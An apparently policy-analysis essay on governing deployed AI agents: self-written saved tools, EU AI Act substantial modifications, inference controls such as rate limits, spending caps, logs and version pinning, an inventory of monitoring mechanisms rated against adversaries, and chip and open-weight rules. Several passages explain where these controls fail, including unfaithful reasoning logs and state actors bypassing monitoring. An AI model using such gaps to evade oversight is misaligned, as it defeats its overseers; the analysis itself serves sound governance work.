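An agent that can run code can also make its own tools, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. If the harness saves these programs, the agent can reuse them on later tasks.

A saved program gives the agent no new permissions. It can read only the files and reach only the addresses that the interpreter already could. Someone who approved the system based on its access could reasonably say that the approval still holds.

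But the agent may have become much better at using that access. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, so it completes the whole task 35% of the time. After about three attempts, on average, it has a working program. If it can tell that the program works and saves it, it may succeed nearly every time from then on. An evaluator who tested a fresh copy would report a 35% success rate, while the customer's copy, with the same weights, permissions and list of tools, would succeed close to 100% of the time.

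Approvals based on access limit what an agent can affect, but not how effectively it can act. That may be enough if the worst outcome within those limits is tolerable, but not if the approval relied on the agent being bad at something, such as finding weaknesses in the company's own network. In that case the evaluator should test the agent after a period of use, with its saved programs in place, or the company should delete those programs regularly.

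There is little data on how often agents write their own tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. In most of these cases, a person probably decided what to build and used an AI system to write it. He points out that if agents made reliable tools for themselves, the number of public tools could fall, since nobody would need to publish them. A rise in private, self-written tools would therefore be hard to see in data like his.

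### When a change requires a new assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act already has a concept for a system that has changed since its approval. It applies to *high-risk* AI systems, which include those used for recruitment or credit scoring. The company that supplies such a system, its *provider*, must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many uses, the provider does this itself. The requirements for these uses apply from 2 December 2027 under the Digital Omnibus amendments, which Mayer Brown (2026) reports became applicable on 27 July 2026.

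Most agents have no such approval. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the ability to use tools doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. The classification depends mainly on what the system is for. An office assistant that arranges meetings will usually not be high-risk, and any approval it has will be the company's own.

For a high-risk system, the provider needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) of the Act, quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

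Suppose a provider sells an agent that ranks job applications for a recruiter. Replacing one calendar tool with another probably doesn't affect compliance. Adding a tool that lets the agent reject applicants by email, without the recruiter seeing the decision, probably does, because the first assessment relied on human oversight. If the provider had planned for this tool, tested the agent with it and included it in the first assessment, adding it later would not be a substantial modification.

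The law therefore gives providers a reason to assess permissions in advance instead of listing today's products. *Update Opacity* (2026) notes that a system that continues to learn after release doesn't need a new assessment for changes the provider set out and assessed beforehand. It also notes that unplanned changes in how a system connects to outside software can require one if they affect compliance. A provider couldn't satisfy this rule by writing that the agent may use any tool, since it would then have to show that the system complies whichever tool it uses.

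*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is stricter, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. It advises providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is good advice for an agent with narrow tools, but nobody could complete the inventory for an agent with an open code interpreter, which is a strong reason not to give one to a high-risk system.

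The fourth premise also conflicts with the law in these cases. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 9 requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life. A provider that ignored every change after release would break this rule, although the Act doesn't require a full set of tests whenever a tool changes.

### Who is responsible for a changed system

The AI Act divides responsibility by role, and a company's role can change with what it does.

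The developer of a general-purpose model has duties concerning the model, which include assessing how people might use it as an agent if it poses systemic risk. The European Commission refers developers to the parts of the Code of Practice on autonomy and tool use, but describes its views on agents as "only preliminary". Developers can test typical tools and dangerous combinations, but they can't know every tool a customer will connect.

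The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for the model and tools together. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system's performance. If the deployer makes a substantial modification, it takes on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1)(b), as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains. In the example, a recruitment agency that added the rejection tool itself might therefore have to carry out a conformity assessment. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the original provider would still generally have to give the agency the information and technical access it needs.

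Outside the high-risk rules, the deployer still makes many important decisions. Dziennik.pl's *Agent AI sam kupuje, rezerwuje i wysyła wiadomości. Kto odpowie za błąd?*, a Polish press article on liability for agents' mistakes, points out that a firm that connects an agent to its email, purchasing or payment accounts sets the agent's permissions and decides which actions need a person's approval. It warns that an internal rule against an action may not protect the firm from an outsider's claim if the agent was technically able to take it. Contract law, data protection and payment rules may all apply, because the AI Act doesn't settle who pays for every kind of damage.

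Tool suppliers have the fewest duties. Article 25(4) of the Act as adopted requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a tool built into it to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. Suppliers who make their tools public under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The code for many MCP servers is public on GitHub, so the exemption could cover a large share of them.

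Written agreements may still cover much of the actual use of tools. Stein found that servers published by registered companies account for only 8,469 of the tools in his collection, but for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A provider can often negotiate with such a company, or at least choose one that promises notice of changes. It can't expect the same from a volunteer who published a calendar server and may have stopped maintaining it.

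Responsibility is hardest to assign when the supplier alone makes the change. Suppose the recruitment agent's email server could only save drafts at first, and the supplier later adds a tool for sending them. The agent's software reloads the list of tools automatically, so the agent can now send email, although the agency did nothing and the provider may not know. The provider is arguably responsible, because it designed the software to accept new tools automatically and so should have foreseen that some would arrive. This is the most sensible reading, because the provider could have prevented the change with a list of permitted tools, but the definition of substantial modification doesn't clearly settle the matter.

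According to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025), the European Commission announced in December 2025 that its 2026 guidelines would cover responsibilities along the value chain, meaning the companies that contribute to a system. The European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists guidelines on substantial modification. For agents, the guidelines would be most useful if they clarified whether a provider that automatically accepts new tools has "foreseen" them, and whether it must have tested that kind of tool before a new one counts as foreseen.

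## Limiting what a model can do while it runs

Making a company responsible for an agent achieves little unless the company has control over it. *Control* here means the power to find out and limit what a deployed system can do. Several parties usually share it.

A bank whose programmers use a coding agent shares control of it with the developer that trained the model and the company that hosts it (often the same company). The bank is the deployer, and its programmers are the users. The developer can change the weights and knows how the model did in safety tests, but it has never seen the bank's internal tools. The hosting company runs the model on its own computers and can count tokens and cut off access, though it may have promised not to keep the text. The bank chooses the tools and the budget but can't inspect the weights. The programmers decide what to ask and how often to retry. Each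 party can limit its own part of the system, but none knows enough to say what the whole system can do.

### What each instrument bounds

| Instrument | Who can apply it | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit per call | Hosting company, deployer | The length of one response | The number of calls |
| Declared maximum budget | Developer, deployer | Nothing, unless software enforces it | Use above the declared figure |
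| Rate limit | Hosting company | The speed of use | The total over time |
| Spending cap | Hosting company, deployer | The total for a day or month | The next day or month |
| Tool permissions | Deployer | What the system can read or change | How well it uses that access |
| Version pinning | Deployer, if the hosting company offers it | Changes to the weights | Changes to tools, memory and budget |
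| Logs | Hosting company, deployer | Nothing directly | Harm that happens before anyone reads them |
| Customer checks | Hosting company, owner of the chips | Who gets access | What an accepted customer does |
| Withdrawal of access | Hosting company | Further use | Answers and programs already delivered |

Rate limits differ widely between customers. According to Ansari, who collected companies' documentation in May 2026, Anthropic's first-tier customers could send 30,000 input tokens a minute and its fourth-tier customers up to 10 million. AISI's cybersecurity runs use up to 50 million tokens, mostly input. If every token counted against the limit, a 50-million-token run would take about 28 hours in the first tier and five minutes in the fourth.

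A daily token limit slows a patient user without stopping them. Suppose an attempt at some task uses a million tokens and succeeds 1% of the time. A limit of 50 million tokens a day allows 50 attempts, which give a 39% chance of at least one success. After a week the chance is 97%.

Many companies now cap what their staff spend on AI, mainly to save money. ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* cites unconfirmed reports that Apple cut some engineers' allowance from $300 to $200 a day, and says that Uber set a limit of $1,500 a month. These limits are well above what a capable agent needs. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, $200 a day would pay for twenty of its cybersecurity runs. A dollar cap also allows more use as prices fall, and IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* quotes an economist at Ramp, an expense-management company, who says that competition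 between the big developers is lowering token prices.

Spending caps can still help with control if reaching one makes a person look at what the system is doing. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes an advertising agency, PMG, that limits staff to $50 a day and talks to those who hit the limit more than once before giving them a larger budget or advice on other models. Ramp bars staff from using leading models for certain tasks that repeat overnight, which limits unattended repetition more directly than a daily cap does.

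*Version pinning* means requesting one fixed version of a model, so that an update reaches the product only after the deployer has retested it. It protects the deployer from an unannounced change of model, but not from a new tool or a larger budget. A pin stops working when the hosting company retires the version. According to Ansari, OpenAI announces retirements in advance, which gives customers time to test the replacement.

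Withdrawing access is the strongest of these controls, because no budget or tool helps a user who can't reach the model. Anthropic's usage policy provides for slowing a customer's access, then suspending it, then ending it. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a sudden suspension hurts customers who depend on the system and did nothing wrong.

### Three proposals

Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi, a researcher at the French institute Inria, presented three reforms at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. As Caparelli Piochi describes them:

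1. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call. Signed specifications of the programming interface, and logs good enough for an audit, would let others check the figure.
2. Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum.
3. Companies would log the model's full reasoning in high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request. Developers would also disclose training methods that make written reasoning a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

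He suggests adding these to the EU's Code of Practice as technical annexes, and says that none of them requires a research breakthrough. This is true of the first two. The declaration does not itself limit the model, but it would mean that a developer could no longer sell a long reasoning budget and test only a short one. The Code already calls on developers to match what a relevant attacker could do. An attacker may make more than one call at the maximum, so evaluators should test with at least the declared figure.

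The third proposal is weaker. Caparelli Piochi accepts that written reasoning can differ from what determined the answer, and that making it reliable remains an open research problem. An auditor therefore can't conclude much from an innocent-looking chain of thought. A log of the agent's actions is more dependable because it records whether the agent called a tool or opened a file, however honestly the model described its reasons.

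Deployers often can't keep the reasoning log themselves. In the documentation Ansari collected, Anthropic offered customers the model's reasoning in full, in summary or not at all, while OpenAI gave them only summaries. Google showed the reasoning in its own console, but software connected to the model received only a signed code instead. A bank using OpenAI's models would have to rely on the hosting company to keep the full record.

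### From one call to a whole task

Caparelli Piochi points out that a single agent task can involve hundreds of calls, yet his first proposal covers the budget for one call. The total is

tokens for the task = tokens per call × calls per agent × number of agents

Suppose each call is limited to 128,000 output tokens, the maximum for GPT-6 Astra, and uses all of them at $40 per million.

| Arrangement | Output tokens | Cost |
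|---|---|---|
| One call | 128,000 | $5.12 |
| One agent, 400 calls | 51 million | about $2,050 |
| Ten agents, 400 calls each | 512 million | about $20,500 |

Each of the 4,000 calls in the last row complies with the limit, but the task has used 4,000 times the declared budget. A useful declaration would therefore also give a maximum for the whole task, including any agents the first agent starts. The deployer can best enforce this maximum because its harness tracks which calls belong together. The hosting company may see only a stream of requests from one account, so it can limit the account as a backstop.

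Caparelli Piochi also says that the combined computation of agents can far exceed what it took to train the model. That can be true of all customers' tasks together. By Ord's rough figures for a model at the level of GPT-4, use overtakes pretraining after about ten billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. But a single task that writes 51 million tokens with gpt-oss-120b takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a nine-millionth of the model's estimated training compute. A task can therefore be long enough to change what an agent achieves and still be far too small to be noticeable in a large hosting company's total, so companies that want to detect such tasks have to look at individual accounts.

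### How ready the instruments are

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published the most detailed inventory of these instruments in September 2026. Ansari lists twenty, of which six monitor use, seven verify claims about that use and seven enforce limits, and rates how ready each one is using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS.

Fifteen of the twenty rest on technology already in commercial use, including token counts, identified accounts, rate limits, tool permissions and suspension. Regulators could require such measures without waiting for inventions. But the rating means only that a product with the underlying technology exists. For example, companies report the results of capability tests, which is enough for the top rating, but none of the four gives outsiders a cryptographic way to check that the report is true.

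The mechanisms that would provide this proof are among the five that are not ready. One uses protected hardware to certify which model and software produced an answer. The hardware exists, but the four companies don't offer the certificate through their ordinary model services. Another produces a mathematical proof that a particular model carried out the computation, but generating the proof still takes far too much computing power for leading models. Until such methods are practical, a deployer who has pinned a version, or a regulator who has received a budget declaration, mostly has to trust what the hosting company says.

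Ansari then rated every mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model. The results differ sharply between adversaries:

| Adversary | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with low capability | 13 |
| User with medium capability | 6 |
| User with the resources of a state | 3 |
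| Deployer with the resources of a state | 0 |

Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate against the state deployer and three partly effective. The main reason is that most of the mechanisms work only if whoever runs the model cooperates, and a state can run one on its own computers. One of the three partial ratings looks generous. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit because a deployer must still go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a government that wants only a few results doesn't need that scale.

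The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53, or 0.74 with credit for near misses. With only seven cases, one more disagreement would have lowered the 0.53 to about 0.3, assuming the same level of chance agreement. The second rater placed the other two mechanisms one step lower. Ansari counts both among the fifteen, so the lower ratings would reduce that count to thirteen.

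Ansari reports this check only for readiness, so the 240 ratings against adversaries have even less support. He marks one group of them for reconsideration because he had rated the reporting of capability tests adequate against people who retrain a model, though such people could decline to run the tests. The exact counts for users therefore deserve little weight. The result for the state deployer is more secure because it follows from who owns the computers, and different raters would probably reach it too.

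### Privacy, expense and lost usefulness

Unlike monitoring a training run, which reveals what a developer is doing, monitoring inference reveals what individual people ask. Ansari compares this to the surveillance of communications, and says it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws allow monitoring detailed enough for enforcement. It may also be unclear which law applies, because a request can come from one country, go to a company in a second and run in a data centre in a third.

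Companies limit this intrusion by deleting records. OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default in May 2026 and offered some customers no retention at all. Google kept its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. An investigator who learned of an incident four months later would find the ordinary logs deleted. Keeping them for years would help that investigator, but it would also create a large store of medical questions, legal problems and business plans that could be stolen. Caparelli Piochi's plan to log full reasoning only in high-risk uses is a reasonable compromise, but the EU's legal category of high-risk systems excludes most general office agents, including those with access to a company's email and files.

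Logs are easier to store than to read. A run that writes a million tokens produces around 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Another model will do most of the reading, so the company has to know how often that model misses something.

Tight limits can also make a system less safe. ITPro's *Tokenmaxxing crackdowns and AI cybersecurity risks* quotes a security consultant who warns that shortening prompts to save tokens can remove security instructions and rules for handling data. She also warns that staff whose allowance is too small may turn to unapproved services, where their employer has no logs and no limits. Neither warning is a measurement, but the second seems plausible when staff have deadlines to meet.

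Some useful work needs the same large token budgets that worry evaluators. A security team searching its own network for weaknesses benefits from 50 million tokens for the same reason an intruder would. A uniform cap low enough to stop the intruder would also stop the team, so hosting companies have a good reason to give larger budgets to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

### A rule on rented chips

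A US rule issued in November 2026 covers inference by restricting access to the chips it runs on. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent time on the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, issued the rule against this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

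Under the rule, a chip seller needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The seller is expected to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

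The BIS rule covers more than shipments. Data centres that work as one unit count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips already in place can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to restricted customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for restricted customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

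The threshold measures the capacity of the chips, so it applies whether they are training a model or running one, but it is a very loose limit on what a model can do. For 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million units correspond to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If the chips achieved a tenth of that, they could generate about 7 million tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b, the equivalent of a 50-million-token run every seven seconds. The rule therefore hardly affects a company that wants a few very good answers, though it can restrict one that wants to train a large model or serve a whole country.

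The rule's reach is also uncertain in other ways. Its text excludes data centres inside the United States. The agency had earlier advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

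### Open and stolen weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a hosting company. Users then set their own budgets, and nobody else can keep logs or withdraw access. For such models, Caparelli Piochi replaces the budget declaration with a statement in the *model card*, the document that developers publish alongside a model. Users and regulators can then see how much the model gains from longer reasoning, but the statement can't limit how much reasoning anyone uses.

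Ord argues that the cost of inference partly limits what people can do with an open model. If the model reaches a given level of capability only by reasoning at great length, every user has to pay for that reasoning, whereas the developer has already paid for capability gained through pretraining. This makes the model less attractive to both honest users and criminals, so the benefits and dangers of releasing it are both smaller. Ord first made this argument in early 2025 without much qualification. In the later version, Ord says that heavy inference would only "somewhat lower the importance of open-weight models".

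Cost restrains widespread use far more than occasional use. Ord takes 1,000 tokens as a typical answer and imagines someone using 100,000 times that amount on a few important tasks, or 100 million tokens per answer. With gpt-oss-120b, an H100 chip running at a tenth of its peak speed would generate that many tokens in about three hours. Giving a million people one such answer each would take around 4,000 chips running for a month. A model with a trillion weights, all of them active, would need about 23 days of one chip's time per answer, but a small organisation that can rent a few dozen chips could still run it for occasional use.

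Ord concedes that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of the extra tokens, and the user also needs some way to recognise a good answer. These obstacles probably protect the public more than the price does, at least for tasks whose results nobody can check automatically.

Both kinds of protection can weaken after release. People find better harnesses and search methods, and these work on weights that are already public. Computing also gets cheaper. If prices fall fourfold each year, a task that costs $10,000 at release will cost about $160 three years later. A hosting company could respond by tightening its limits, but nobody can recall published weights.

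According to Ord, stolen weights save a thief the cost of training, and that saving shrinks as training to a fixed level gets cheaper. A thief who wanted to run the model for a large market would spend much more on inference than the theft had saved. This argument depends on developers no longer increasing their spending on training. That has become less plausible, since developers such as xAI have reportedly spent heavily on reinforcement learning, and a thief would get the full benefit of that spending with the weights.

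The expense of inference is therefore a poor reason for developers to protect their weights less carefully. Rate limits, logs and suspension work only while the hosting company alone can run the model, so they don't restrict someone who has stolen the weights. The November export rule offers little help. Morrison Foerster reports that it deleted an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created. The agency had already said that it would not enforce the rule containing that category.

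A developer can prevent dangerous uses of an open model only before publishing it. A developer who tests the model only with the budget an attacker could afford today assumes that prices won't fall and methods won't improve. It would be safer to test with the best harness available and the budget an attacker might afford several years later, and to delay the release if the results are still rising towards a dangerous level.
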